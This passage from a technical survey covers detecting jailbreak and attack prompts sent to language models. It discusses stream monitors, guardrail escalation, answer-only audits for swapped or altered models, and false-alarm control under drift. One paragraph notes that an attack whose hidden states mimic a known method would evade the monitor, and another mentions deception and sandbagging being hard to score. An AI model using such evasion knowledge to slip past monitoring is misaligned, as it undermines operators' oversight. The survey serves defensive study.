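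Their streams also contain only attack prompts, so the experiments don't measure how benign prompts dilute the evidence. If the reference set were benign, and benign prompts averaged 1 and malicious ones 3.5, the average over ten prompts would reach 2.386 only with at least six malicious prompts. The closest experiment alternated prompts from an unseen source with prompts from known sources. Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the unseen stretches when the source changed every 12 prompts, but in only 8% when it changed every 3. The known attacks lowered the average much as benign prompts would.

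### Windowed and cumulative evidence

Persist-3 forgets everything before the last 12 prompts. Qian and colleagues compared it with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream. SR-DKW takes the largest p-value across the known sources for each prompt, so that a prompt counts as unusual only if it fits none of them. It then updates a running total, which starts at zero:

new R = (1 + old R) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p)),

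where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and each factor works like a bet that p will be small. Statisticians call this a Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, hence "SR". "DKW" stands for the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which the method uses to raise every p-value as a precaution against an unlucky calibration set. A version called SR-RAW omits this adjustment.

Cumulative evidence helps when each prompt is only slightly unusual. Suppose λ = 1 and every adjusted p-value is 0.4. Each factor is then 1.2, and on the fourteenth prompt R passes 69, the SR-DKW threshold in the main comparison. With ten sources and 99 calibration scores each, the adjustment adds about 0.17, so the unadjusted p-values would be about 0.23. The average of −log p would be about 1.5 in every window, and Persist-3 would never raise an alarm.

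The main comparison covered eleven attack methods and four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each run, Qian and colleagues held out one method as the unseen source. They set every detector's threshold to allow alarms on at most 1% of validation streams from one known source and at most 5% of those that switched between two known sources. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts. Streams with the unseen source switched to it halfway, and only alarms after the switch counted as detections.

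| Detector | Prompts it uses | Streams with an unseen source detected |
|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | Last 12 | 45.8% |
| SR-DKW | All | 64.8% |
| SR-DKW, truncated | Last 10 | 37.7% |
| SR-RAW | All | 72.0% |
| SR-RAW, truncated | Last 10 | 54.5% |

On 1,835 streams from a single known source, Persist-3 and SR-DKW raised no false alarms and SR-RAW raised 8. The best evidence that memory matters comes from comparing the truncated versions with the full ones, because they differ only in memory, whereas Persist-3 and SR-DKW also differ in how they combine sources and adjust p-values. The 95% intervals for Persist-3 (34% to 63%) and SR-DKW (49% to 79%) are wide because there were only eleven attack methods.

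The zero false alarms also deserve some caution because Qian and colleagues designed this split of the data after seeing earlier detection results, and they call the evaluation exploratory. On a second split of the same prompts, using shorter streams, Persist-3 raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams and detected 41.4% of the unseen sources, compared with 46.7% on the first split under the same conditions.

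Cumulative detectors raise more false alarms on long streams because they carry forward evidence from earlier prompts. In a follow-up with fixed thresholds, Qian and colleagues lengthened the streams from a single known source and recorded how many triggered a false alarm.

| Length of stream | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts | 0.05% | 0% |
| 200 prompts | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 prompts | 1.0% | 14.8% |

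The main comparison used thresholds suited to streams of 1,000 prompts, so its results don't show what would happen after 100,000. In that comparison, SR-RAW needed a threshold of about 3 × 10^39, while SR-DKW needed 69. This is probably because some calibration sets make ordinary prompts look slightly unusual, and the recursion compounds this error hundreds of times. Anyone running a cumulative detector would have to reset it regularly or use a test with a guarantee for unlimited streams. Qian and colleagues don't prove such a guarantee for SR-DKW or SR-RAW.

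### Attacks that resemble known ones

Persist-3 can detect a new source only if that source differs enough from every known one. Qian and colleagues define the nearest-source separation as the average of −log p against the best-fitting known source, minus the threshold. Across the eleven attack methods, this separation had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate.

This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the separation is computed from the held-out method's test prompts with the same p-values that the detector averages. A source with a high separation must therefore cross the threshold often. The correlation confirms that the nearest source limits detection, as the design implies, but an operator can't use it to predict the detection rate for an attack nobody has seen. It also suggests that an attacker could evade the monitor by making a new method's hidden states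 resemble those of a known one. If the p-values of the new prompts have the same distribution as those of a known source, no detector based on these p-values can tell the two apart, however much memory it has.

Qian and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the power of Persist-3. Write W for the length of the window, K for the number of known sources and n for the number of calibration scores per source. If the separation is Δ, and the last W + 2 prompts are independent draws from the new source, then the probability that the alarm condition holds is at least

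1 − 3K exp(−2WΔ² / (log(n + 1))²).

When W = 10, Δ = 1, K = 10 and n = 99, the exponential is about 0.39. Multiplying it by 30 gives 11.7, so the lower bound on the probability is −10.7, which is vacuous. Guaranteeing 90% power would require a window of about 61 prompts. With one benign reference instead of ten sources, it would still require 37.

The bound is weak because it depends only on the range of −log p, not on how much the values vary. Suppose every prompt from the new source scores as more extreme than all 99 calibration scores of every known source. Every window average is then 4.6 and detection is certain, but with a threshold of 2.386 the bound guarantees only a 71% chance of detection. More calibration data weakens the bound further by widening the range. With 999 scores per source, the window it requires for 90% power at a separation of 1 grows from 61 to 137.

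A rough calculation that includes the spread is more encouraging. If −log p has a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of ten prompts has a standard error of 0.38, so a separation of 1 is about 2.6 standard errors. If the averages are roughly normal, each falls below the threshold about 0.4% of the time. The power is then at least 87% or so, even if all ten sources are equally close. The bound therefore shows what detection depends on, but it doesn't help in choosing the window, and the experiments are better evidence of how well Persist-3 works.

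The corresponding bound on false alarms is just as loose. With 99 calibration scores and a threshold of 2.386, it limits the false alarm probability at any given prompt to about 12%. If the p-values were independent and uniform, a single window would cross that threshold only about 0.05% of the time.

### Adding a monitor to a guardrail

Qian and colleagues also asked how many more attacks a system would stop with a stream monitor added to a guardrail that checks prompts one by one. They used MTK, a jailbreak defence from 2026, and Prompt Guard 2, an open-source classifier. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream, for instance to a stricter review. They replayed recorded streams for one model, Llama-2-7B-chat. These streams contained 1,729 occurrences of successful attacks, and they counted every escalated attack as stopped.

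| Guardrail | Attacks blocked alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The monitors added 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points, but the system also escalated another 8% to 16% of the prompts in these streams. Only 5 to 8 of every 100 extra escalations stopped an attack that would have succeeded.

These gains don't show that the monitors are good at choosing which prompts to escalate. Adding any trigger to a guardrail can only increase the number of attacks it blocks, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, so the monitors should be compared with another trigger that escalates equally often. Their figures allow a rough comparison with random escalation. The streams contained 29,200 prompts, and MTK alone missed 1,047 of the successful attacks. On streams that switched between known sources, MTK intervened on 62%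 of prompts. If it did the same here, escalating the remaining prompts at random would have stopped about 9 successful attacks per 100 escalations, compared with 7.3 for Persist-3 and 7.7 for SR-DKW. For Prompt Guard 2, the same calculation gives about 6 for random escalation, compared with 5.3 for Persist-3 and 5.8 for SR-DKW. On these figures, much of the extra blocking could come simply from escalating more prompts, though the monitors may still be worth having as a warning that a new attack method has appeared.

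## Tests that see only the model's answers

Most of the tests described so far need a model's parameters or hidden states. A company that uses a model through an API usually has access to neither, though it can record the model's answers. Two-sample tests on answers exist, but researchers designed nearly all of them to detect a change in the model, not in the prompts.

An answer depends on both. If prompt x arrives with probability π(x), and the model M gives answer y to it with probability M(y | x), the answers as a whole follow the distribution

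P(y) = Σ π(x) M(y | x), summed over all prompts x.

A batch test keeps M fixed and looks for a change in π that affects the model's behaviour. But almost any change in π also changes the text of the answers. A test on the raw text would flag a batch of tax questions because the answers are about tax, even if the model treated them like any other request. Tests for a changed model avoid this problem by holding π fixed. They send the same prompts to both models, so only the models can cause a difference in the answers.

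### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) tests whether companies that sell access to Meta's open-weight Llama models serve the models Meta released. (This is a different Gao from the one cited for the kernel test on image features.) A provider can save money by quantizing a model, or storing its parameters at lower precision. It can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Both change the distribution of answers, and the provider may not tell its customers.

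The test uses MMD, the kernel-based distance between two distributions. For two answers to the same prompt, the kernel counts the positions where their tokens match. If each word is a token, "The server is down" and "The server is up" have a similarity of 3 because their first three words match. Answers to different prompts have a similarity of 0.

This zero makes the test useless for a batch of incoming prompts. If no prompt appears more than once across the batch and the reference sample, every pair of answers has similarity 0. The MMD estimate is then 0 for every assignment of labels, and a permutation test gives p = 1. Removing the same-prompt condition would bring back the tax problem, because answers on the same subject share more words than answers on different subjects.

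The squared MMD for one prompt with this kernel, called the Hamming kernel, is the sum of the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. It therefore misses changes in how words combine. Suppose one model answers "yes, always" or "no, never" equally often, and another answers "yes, never" or "no, always" equally often. Each word appears at each position equally often in both models' answers, so the MMD is zero. A kernel that compares whole answers would detect this difference, but long answers rarely repeat word for word, so a small sample contains hardly any matches.

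To get a p-value, Gao and colleagues simulated the null hypothesis by drawing both samples from the reference model 1,000 times and recording the statistic each time. In the main experiments, five models wrote continuations of up to 50 tokens for 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. With an average of 10 answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level against quantized and watermarked versions of the models. It had much less power against half-precision versions, which differ least from the originals.

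Many APIs return text without marking token boundaries, so the researchers also compared answers character by character. This made some changes harder to detect. For Llama-3.1 8B, the power with 10 answers per prompt was as follows.

| What replaced Llama-3.1 8B | Power at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| The same model at 4-bit precision | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
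| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model at 8-bit precision | 7% |

The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. It detected a change in a Llama model's continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time after the model had trained on code for only 42 steps.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model offered by one of nine providers. They compared each endpoint with the full-precision and half-precision versions of its model, and flagged it only if it differed from both at the 1% level. An endpoint that matched either version would therefore be wrongly flagged at most 1% of the time. They flagged 11 of the 31, and no single test cost more than a dollar. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most flagged endpoints. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers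 that passed.

One flagged endpoint, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B, was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a large distance doesn't always mean worse answers. On a set of coding problems, the distance explained about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between versions. In some pairs, both versions nearly always failed, and the distance was large because they failed in different ways.

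### Choosing prompts that reveal a change

Later tests made this kind of audit cheaper or turned it into continuous monitoring. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint every few hours, 800 requests in all. The system turns the first token of each answer into a vector. For each prompt, it then computes the energy distance between the new and original answers, and the sum of these distances is the test statistic.

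The system computes each p-value by reshuffling the labels "new" and "original" only among answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot cause an alarm. It then combines the p-values from successive rounds.

In trials on an endpoint the researchers controlled, Stability Monitor detected changes of model family, model version, serving software and quantization in the first round after each change. It took 18 rounds to detect a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 in temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It raised no false alarms, but the paper doesn't give the total number of rounds. In November 2025, the system recorded changes in nearly every round at one provider of the model Kimi-K2, and none at the model's developer.

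Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler prompts. They ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours, and count how often it picks each one. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, usually distinguished any two of 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. A test with stored reference answers cost less than five cents for each of the four models whose costs they reported.

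The test combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, while Fisher's method gives 0.036. The extra weight helps detect a change that shows up on only one question.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. At temperatures near zero, even a tiny change in the model can make it favour one of them. To find such prompts, they send random ones three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. Detection then costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier tests that see only answers.

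These savings come from choosing the prompts. An operator who tests incoming traffic cannot do this, because users write the prompts, and most of those prompts will reveal little.

### Scoring the answers

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a property of the answers instead of their text. A scorer gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, the scorer was Perspective API, whose toxicity score is meant to reflect the share of readers who would find a text toxic. The test checks whether the scores of two models have the same distribution. Comparing scores suits a batch test better than comparing text does, because a scorer can put answers to unrelated prompts on one scale.

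The audit still sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one. It keeps a running total called the wealth, as if someone were betting that the models differ. The wealth starts at 1, and after each prompt it becomes

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Here b is the score of the original model's answer and b′ the score of the current model's. The function φ, a small neural network, sets the bet. The audit trains it only on earlier prompts, so the bet is fixed before the result is known. Its output lies between −½ and ½, which keeps the wealth positive. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept. The audit flags a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

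### Why the auditor can check at any time

Suppose ε is 0 and φ is 0.25 for a harmless answer and −0.25 for a toxic one. This is a bet that the current model is more toxic than the original. The wealth grows by half if only the current model's answer is toxic, halves if only the original model's answer is toxic, and otherwise stays the same.

If the models are equally toxic, the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so the bet is fair. After two disagreements, the wealth is 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, and the average is still 1. Eight disagreements in a row in the expected direction would raise the wealth to about 25.6 and trigger an alarm.

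If 1,000 audits of unchanged models each start with a wealth of 1, their total wealth is 1,000, and fair bets don't change its expected value. Each audit that raises an alarm stops with a wealth of at least 20, so on average at most 50 audits can ever raise one, because 50 × 20 = 1,000. This 5% limit holds whether the auditor checks once or after every prompt, whereas repeated ordinary tests have no such limit.

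The argument requires every bet to be fair given everything before it. This may be a problem for Stability Monitor, which also relies on this kind of evidence but compares every round with the same original answers. If those answers were unusual by chance, all the later p-values would tend to be too small. Leshin and colleagues don't explain how their system accounts for this.

Richter and colleagues compared their betting audit with an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts. On three unchanged models, the ordinary test raised false alarms in 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% of runs, and the betting audit in 4.2%, 0% and 0%. But each model had only 24 runs, so the totals were four false alarms and one, and the proof is a much better reason to prefer betting than this experiment is.

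### Allowing small differences

With ε at 0, the audit will flag even a trivial difference if it gets enough prompts. With a positive ε, the null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε. This distance is the largest gap in average φ that any permitted network could produce. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet multiplies the wealth by at most (1 + ε)/e^ε on average, which is never more than 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

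Tolerance makes detection slower. The smallest tolerance that Richter and colleagues used was 0.0038, the estimated distance between a model and the same model with different sampling settings. Over 1,000 prompts, this tolerance divides the wealth by about 45, so the bets have to multiply the wealth by about 900 for it to reach 20.

The audit can also miss changes larger than its tolerance. Suppose a model's share of toxic answers rises from 10% to 20%, the scorer labels each answer only "toxic" or "harmless", and the two models' scores are independent. The distance is then almost 0.1, but even the best choice of φ makes the wealth grow by only about 2% per prompt before the division by e^ε. With a tolerance of 0.05, that division would make the wealth shrink in the long run, and the audit would probably never flag the change, even though it is about twice as large as the tolerance.

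The paper's proof that the audit eventually detects every change beyond the tolerance assumes that the network learns to make the wealth grow, which no network could do in this example. An alarm from an audit with a tolerance is still sound evidence, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the difference is within the tolerance.

### What the audit detected

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open-weight models by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints of each. With the tolerance set to zero, the audit detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original model in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. Checkpoints further from the original needed fewer prompts.

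The researchers measured false alarms by comparing each model with itself under different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for the three original models. Nine of the ten Llama checkpoints had no false alarms, and one had two in 24 runs (8%). That result is consistent with a true rate of 5%, which would produce at least two false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time. The ten checkpoints together had only two false alarms in 240 runs.

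Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and describing computer code. They report that average toxicity across these and two other versions of the model ranged only from about 0.07 to 0.11. At low tolerances, the audit still flagged all five fine-tuned models in every run. It flagged a model less often as the tolerance approached that model's estimated distance from the original. Flagging a model at a tolerance above that distance counts as a false alarm, which happened for one model in 3 of 24 runs at each of two tolerances. These alarms could be due to chance, or the estimated distance could have been too low.

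In the translation experiments, the result depended strongly on the tolerance. Richter and colleagues set it to the effect of adding examples to the prompt, reasoning that a developer might accept any change no larger than that. For a small Llama model this effect was slight, and the audit distinguished the model from a better translator in nearly every run after 100 prompts. For a larger Llama model, adding examples raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121. The model it was compared with scored 0.123, and with this higher tolerance the audit found no difference in 600 prompts.

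### Testing the prompts instead of the model

None of these audits tests whether a batch of prompts is contaminated. The closest experiment is Quinzan and colleagues' with code scanners. The conclusions below are therefore inferred from tests built for another purpose, and no experiment described here has tested them.

The betting test should need the least change to compare prompts instead of models. Richter and colleagues derive their audit for any two distributions of scores, so the scores can come from one model's answers to two sets of prompts. An operator could pair each incoming prompt with a new prompt drawn at random from the reference sample, score the model's answers to both, and bet on the difference. The limit on false alarms would hold if benign incoming prompts were independent draws from the same distribution as the reference prompts. Harmless drift in the traffic would break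 that condition.

The operator would lose the advantage of comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose a tenth of benign prompts always get a toxic answer and the rest never do. Two identical models would always get the same score on the same prompt, but two randomly chosen benign prompts would get different scores 18% of the time. The bets would still be fair, but because of this extra noise the operator would need more prompts to detect a change of the same size.

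A score also doesn't remove the influence of content. Suppose a model refuses 2% of coding requests and 10% of medical ones. If the reference sample is 80% coding and 20% medical, the overall refusal rate is 3.6%. A benign batch with the opposite mixture would have a rate of 8.4%. With 500 prompts in the batch and a large reference sample, that gap is nearly four standard errors, although the model treats each kind of request the same way in both samples.

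Matching by task would prevent this false alarm. The operator could compare prompts only with others from the same task, such as coding or medicine, and reshuffle the labels within each task, much as Stability Monitor does within each prompt. If only one task showed a change, Miao and colleagues' combination formula would keep the other tasks from hiding it.

But matching by task also discards information, because a sudden rise in requests for one kind of task may be a sign of an attack. Prompts that fit no known task would have no reference, and an operator who left them out might be removing the prompts that matter. The tasks would also have to be narrow, because even within medicine, questions about doses probably get more refusals than questions about sleep.

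The operator could also send every prompt to a second model and use the difference between the two models' scores as the behaviour score. This would largely remove the effect of a subject that makes both models more cautious, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them would be easier to detect. It would also remove the effect of an attack that works equally well on both.

The operator could set the tolerance from the distance between two ordinary weeks of traffic. The translation experiment suggests that it might have to be large, because a harmless change in how people write their prompts can matter as much as a change of model. Miao and colleagues also found that minor changes to a model's configuration, which includes its system prompt and sampling settings, could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same. The operator could also keep several benign references, such as weekday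 and weekend traffic, and flag a batch only if it differs from all of them. Gao and colleagues used this rule for the two versions of Llama. The rule could still flag a benign batch that mixed weekday and weekend traffic.

Another difficulty with continuous monitoring is that the wealth tends to shrink during a long benign period, especially with a tolerance. If it has fallen to 0.02 when an attack begins, it has to grow 1,000-fold before the alarm sounds. The cumulative detector SR-DKW avoids this by adding 1 to its total before every bet, but it raises more false alarms on long streams. An operator could instead restart the bets every week and set a stricter threshold each time, so that the weekly chances of a false alarm add up to an acceptable total.

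### What the scorer leaves unseen

A test on scores can detect only the changes its scorer measures. Toxicity scores would probably not change if a batch led the model to write insecure code in a polite tone. A test on refusal rates would also miss this batch if the model complied with benign coding requests just as often. No scorer that reads only the answers could distinguish the click farm from a website tester.

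Using several scorers would cover more kinds of behaviour. Richter and colleagues note that the network φ can take several scores at once, but their method then allows only one overall tolerance. To set separate tolerances, they suggest running one test per behaviour, each at a stricter level. They also acknowledge that some behaviours, such as deception or deliberate underperformance, have no reliable score and may be hard to recognise from a prompt and its answer alone.

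The test can work with an inaccurate scorer. When Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores, the audit needed more prompts but eventually detected changes about as often. They also argue that a score only loosely related to the behaviour of interest can be useful, though something unrelated may then trigger the alarm. For a batch of prompts, the most likely unrelated cause is their subject matter. Random errors average out over many prompts, but a scorer that consistently gives higher toxicity scores to answers about crime would make a batch from crime novelists look suspicious, and more data would make this false alarm more likely.

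## What makes the false positive rate hold

A test at the 1% level flags 1% of clean batches only if the assumption behind its threshold holds for those batches. The tests described so far set their thresholds in five ways, each with its own assumption.

### Five ways to set a threshold

In the table below, a guarantee is exact if the false positive rate stays at or below the chosen level at every sample size, provided the assumption holds. It is approximate if the rate only approaches the chosen level as the sample size grows, and empirical if it is based on how often the test raised alarms on past data.

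| Source of the threshold | Example | Assumption about clean data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| t approximation | CodeSIFT | Independent scores with equal true averages, in samples large enough for the averages to be nearly normal | Approximate |
| Permutation | Stability Monitor | Exchangeable scores | Exact |
| Simulated null | Model Equality Testing | The simulator produces data just as the clean source does | Exact if the simulator is right |
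| Conformal ranks | The p-value of a single prompt | The new prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts | Exact on average over calibration sets |
| Validation streams | Persist-3 | Later clean streams resemble the validation streams | Empirical |

An exact guarantee isn't always safer than an empirical one. A permutation test is exact if the scores are exchangeable, but scores from real traffic may not be. An empirical guarantee based on validation streams recorded from real traffic at least takes that traffic's oddities into account.

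Validation streams can also give an exact guarantee if the operator sets the threshold by rank. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) presents a detector for groups of software agents that jointly probe a web service. It records the highest score in each of 299 benign streams and sets the threshold at the third highest of these values. If a new benign stream is exchangeable with the others, its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 3 in 300, or 1%. Because the threshold is based on each stream's highest score, the guarantee covers every check made during a stream of similar length. The paper states that it does not claim a 1% false positive rate in production at every scale.

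For Persist-3, Qian and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept alarms under a cap. With few validation streams, this rule can produce a false positive rate above the cap. Suppose an operator has 100 clean validation streams and lowers the threshold until just before a second one would raise an alarm. The observed rate is 1%, but the next clean stream has about a 2 in 101 chance of raising an alarm.

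### Exchangeability

If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labels doesn't change their joint distribution, the real arrangement is one more random arrangement. With B random reshuffles, the observed statistic is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, apart from ties. This is why the permutation p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1), where b is the number of reshuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact if no two reshuffles are equivalent and none is equivalent to the real arrangement. Repeated reshuffles make the test slightly conservative.

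Leaving out the "+1" can double the false positive rate. With 100 reshuffles, b/B is at most 1% when b is 0 or 1, and a clean batch gets one of these values with probability 2/101. A test at the 1% level then flags about 2% of clean batches.

Scores can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose a software update raises every score by the same unknown amount, and the operator scores both sets after the update. The scores all depend on the update, but shuffling the labels still doesn't change their joint distribution. If the operator scored the reference before the update and the batch after it, the scores are not exchangeable.

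Choosing which batch to test can also break exchangeability. If an analyst looks over 20 clean batches and tests only the one with the most unusual scores, a test at the 1% level will flag it about 18% of the time.

A permutation test is exact for the null hypothesis that the two distributions of scores are equal. It may be wrong, even in large samples, for the weaker hypothesis that only the averages are equal (*Prepivoted permutation tests*, 2021). Reshuffling mixes the two sets, so a permutation test on the difference in averages, like the pooled t-test, would flag about 4% of benign batches at the 1% level if a batch of 30 had twice the variance of a reference sample of 400.

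The operator can fix this with little extra work by dividing the difference in averages by Welch's standard error and recomputing both for every reshuffle. Chung and Romano (2013) analysed this remedy in general form in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*. With this change, the test is still exact if the distributions are equal, and approximately right if only the averages are equal. In simulations in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the test rejected too often with the plain difference and at about the right rate with the divided one. CodeSIFT could use this version in place of the t approximation, since it already computes Welch's statistic.

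### Harmless drift

Suppose benign scores now average 0.1 standard deviations higher than when the operator collected the reference, perhaps because users have started writing slightly longer prompts. The change is barely visible in single prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, a new prompt scores higher than a reference prompt 53% of the time instead of 50%.

The average score of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or 0.032 standard deviations. If the reference is so large that its own error is negligible, an upward drift of 0.1 standard deviations in benign scores amounts to 3.16 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 1% level flags anything above 2.33 standard errors, so it would flag about 80% of these benign batches. It would flag about 9% with 100 prompts per batch and almost 100% with 10,000. A permutation test would do no better, because its guarantee doesn't cover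 scores that have drifted.

Drift can also hide an attack. If benign scores have fallen by 0.1 standard deviations and the malicious prompts raise the batch average by the same amount, the two changes cancel. The test then flags the batch about 1% of the time instead of 80%.

Audits of benchmarks provide evidence that a mismatched reference causes such errors. These audits check whether a developer trained a model on a published benchmark's questions. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, uses a one-sided t-test to compare how familiar the model seems with the suspect texts and with reference texts that the developer did not train on. The method resembles a batch test and also needs a reference from the same distribution as the suspect texts.

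*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method under good and bad conditions. The method raised no false alarms in 16 checks when the suspect and reference texts were closely matched parts of the same collection. The paper then tested it on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data, using the official training and test portions of several benchmarks. For all three model sizes, the method flagged the training portions of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and DROP, a reading benchmark, although OLMo 2's developers had not trained on either.

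The method counts p-values below 0.1 as detections, so six false alarms in six checks are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the checks reuse the same two benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two portions of a benchmark may differ in difficulty, style or construction. Their headline result, 201 correct outcomes out of 335, isn't a false positive rate because it covers three methods and includes missed detections.

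Drift also causes false alarms on real chat traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used about a million messages to develop a monitor for groups of accounts that jointly copy a model by collecting its answers. With thresholds set once on early weeks for a nominal 1% false positive rate, the monitor raised alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no such copying. Coordination among ordinary users roughly doubled between two periods of the same log.

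Even a stable reference doesn't cover every harmless activity. Khilar also simulated customers who evaluated the model by running a standard set of maths problems from 3 or 10 accounts. The monitor flagged 79% to 80% of the weeks with such a group of accounts, about the same share as for weeks with actual copying.

### Matching the reference

A stratified permutation test, which reshuffles labels only within each task or language, reduces these false alarms. The operator can instead weight the reference prompts so that their mix of tasks or languages matches the batch's.

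Weighting the reference prompts to match the batch's mix of topics can make the reference average much noisier. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reference prompts are medical and the rest are about coding, while 80% of the batch is medical. The weighted average then depends mostly on those 200 prompts, and is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 312 prompts.

Matching also works only for characteristics that the operator has recorded. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) check for unrecorded differences by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their text alone. Its AUROC was 0.95 when the sets came from different collections, and between 0.48 and 0.54, about chance, when they were random halves of the same collection. A similar check for a batch test should use past batches that the operator believes to be clean, because malicious prompts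 also differ from benign ones in wording.

In a stricter version of the check, Shihab and colleagues require the upper confidence limit of the AUROC to be at most 0.55. This guards against passing the check merely because the sample was small. But even that limit may be too loose for large batches. The drift of 0.1 standard deviations in the example above corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.53, yet it caused false alarms in 80% of batches of 1,000.

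Using a language model to generate a matched reference can cause false positives when the generator has too little data. Zarzecki and colleagues tested Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which generates reference texts in the style of the suspect ones. With only 2,000 documents per dataset, a text classifier could easily tell real texts from artificial ones (AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90), and the method falsely flagged unseen Hacker News posts for all four models. With a generator trained on nearly the full datasets, the AUROCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and those false positives disappeared. An operator who generates benign prompts from a small sample would probably have the same problem.

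A reference set chosen at random doesn't need to be matched to the prompts being tested. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers set aside a random share of their items at the start, so that later audits have a reference that is exchangeable with the rest by design. An operator can approximate this by drawing the reference at random from the same week's traffic as the prompts being tested. This removes drift, but the reference may then include prompts from the attack.

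### Refreshing the reference

The other remedy for drift is to replace the reference from time to time. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a study of computer-network monitoring, recommends recalibrating when drift is observed rather than at fixed intervals. For prompts, an operator could track the alarm rate on accounts known to be honest and replace the reference when that rate rises.

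Khilar recalculated the thresholds every week from the preceding eight weeks. One detector had a false positive rate of 0.7% on whole weekly populations, but the others had rates of 2.9% to 14.2%. The 0.7% is an empirical result, not a guarantee. If each past week supplies one score, a new clean week has a one in nine chance of exceeding all eight. Guaranteeing a 1% rate would take 99 clean weeks, or nearly two years, and traffic that old may no longer resemble current traffic.

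Using whole weeks also reduces the test's power. Suppose the benign average moves randomly from week to week, with a standard deviation of 0.1 relative to the spread of single prompts. For weekly batches of 1,000 prompts, a test that ignores this drift sets its 1% threshold at 0.074 and flags about 24% of clean weeks. The right threshold is 0.244, more than three times as high. With 100,000 prompts a week it would still be 0.233, because more prompts from one week don't average out that week's drift.

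### Contaminated references

A refreshed reference may contain the attack that the test is meant to detect. If 10% of the batch and 5% of the reference are malicious, the expected difference between their averages is half what it would be with a clean reference. At the 1% significance level, this would reduce a test's power from 80% to about 23%. If both sets are equally contaminated, the expected difference is zero and the test flags the batch no more often than it would flag a benign one.

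Rank-based tests can be even more sensitive to malicious prompts in the calibration set. Suppose malicious prompts always score higher than benign ones, and 5 of the 99 calibration prompts are malicious. A new malicious prompt gets the minimum p-value of 0.01 only if it scores higher than all five, which happens one time in six. With a clean calibration set, every malicious prompt would get that p-value.

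The false positive rate usually falls at the same time, so the alarm rate on clean traffic doesn't reveal the problem. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that a conformal test on single data points had a false positive rate of 3% with a clean reference.

| Share of outliers in the reference | False positive rate | Power | Power with a clean reference |
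|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 37% | 39% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 32% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 29% | 41% |

Deleting the most unusual reference points is an unsafe fix because it also removes benign points, which raises the false positive rate. In the same experiments, the rate rose to 3.6%, 4.5% and 5.4%. For example, suppose an operator deletes the two highest of 99 benign calibration scores. A new benign prompt then has a 3% chance of scoring higher than all the remaining ones, but when it does, its p-value is 1/98, or about 1%.

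A better option is to have someone review the most suspicious reference points and remove only the confirmed outliers. This kept the false positive rate between 2.2% and 2.9% and recovered part of the lost power. The review takes labour, and it helps only if the reviewer can recognise a malicious prompt in isolation, which isn't always possible.

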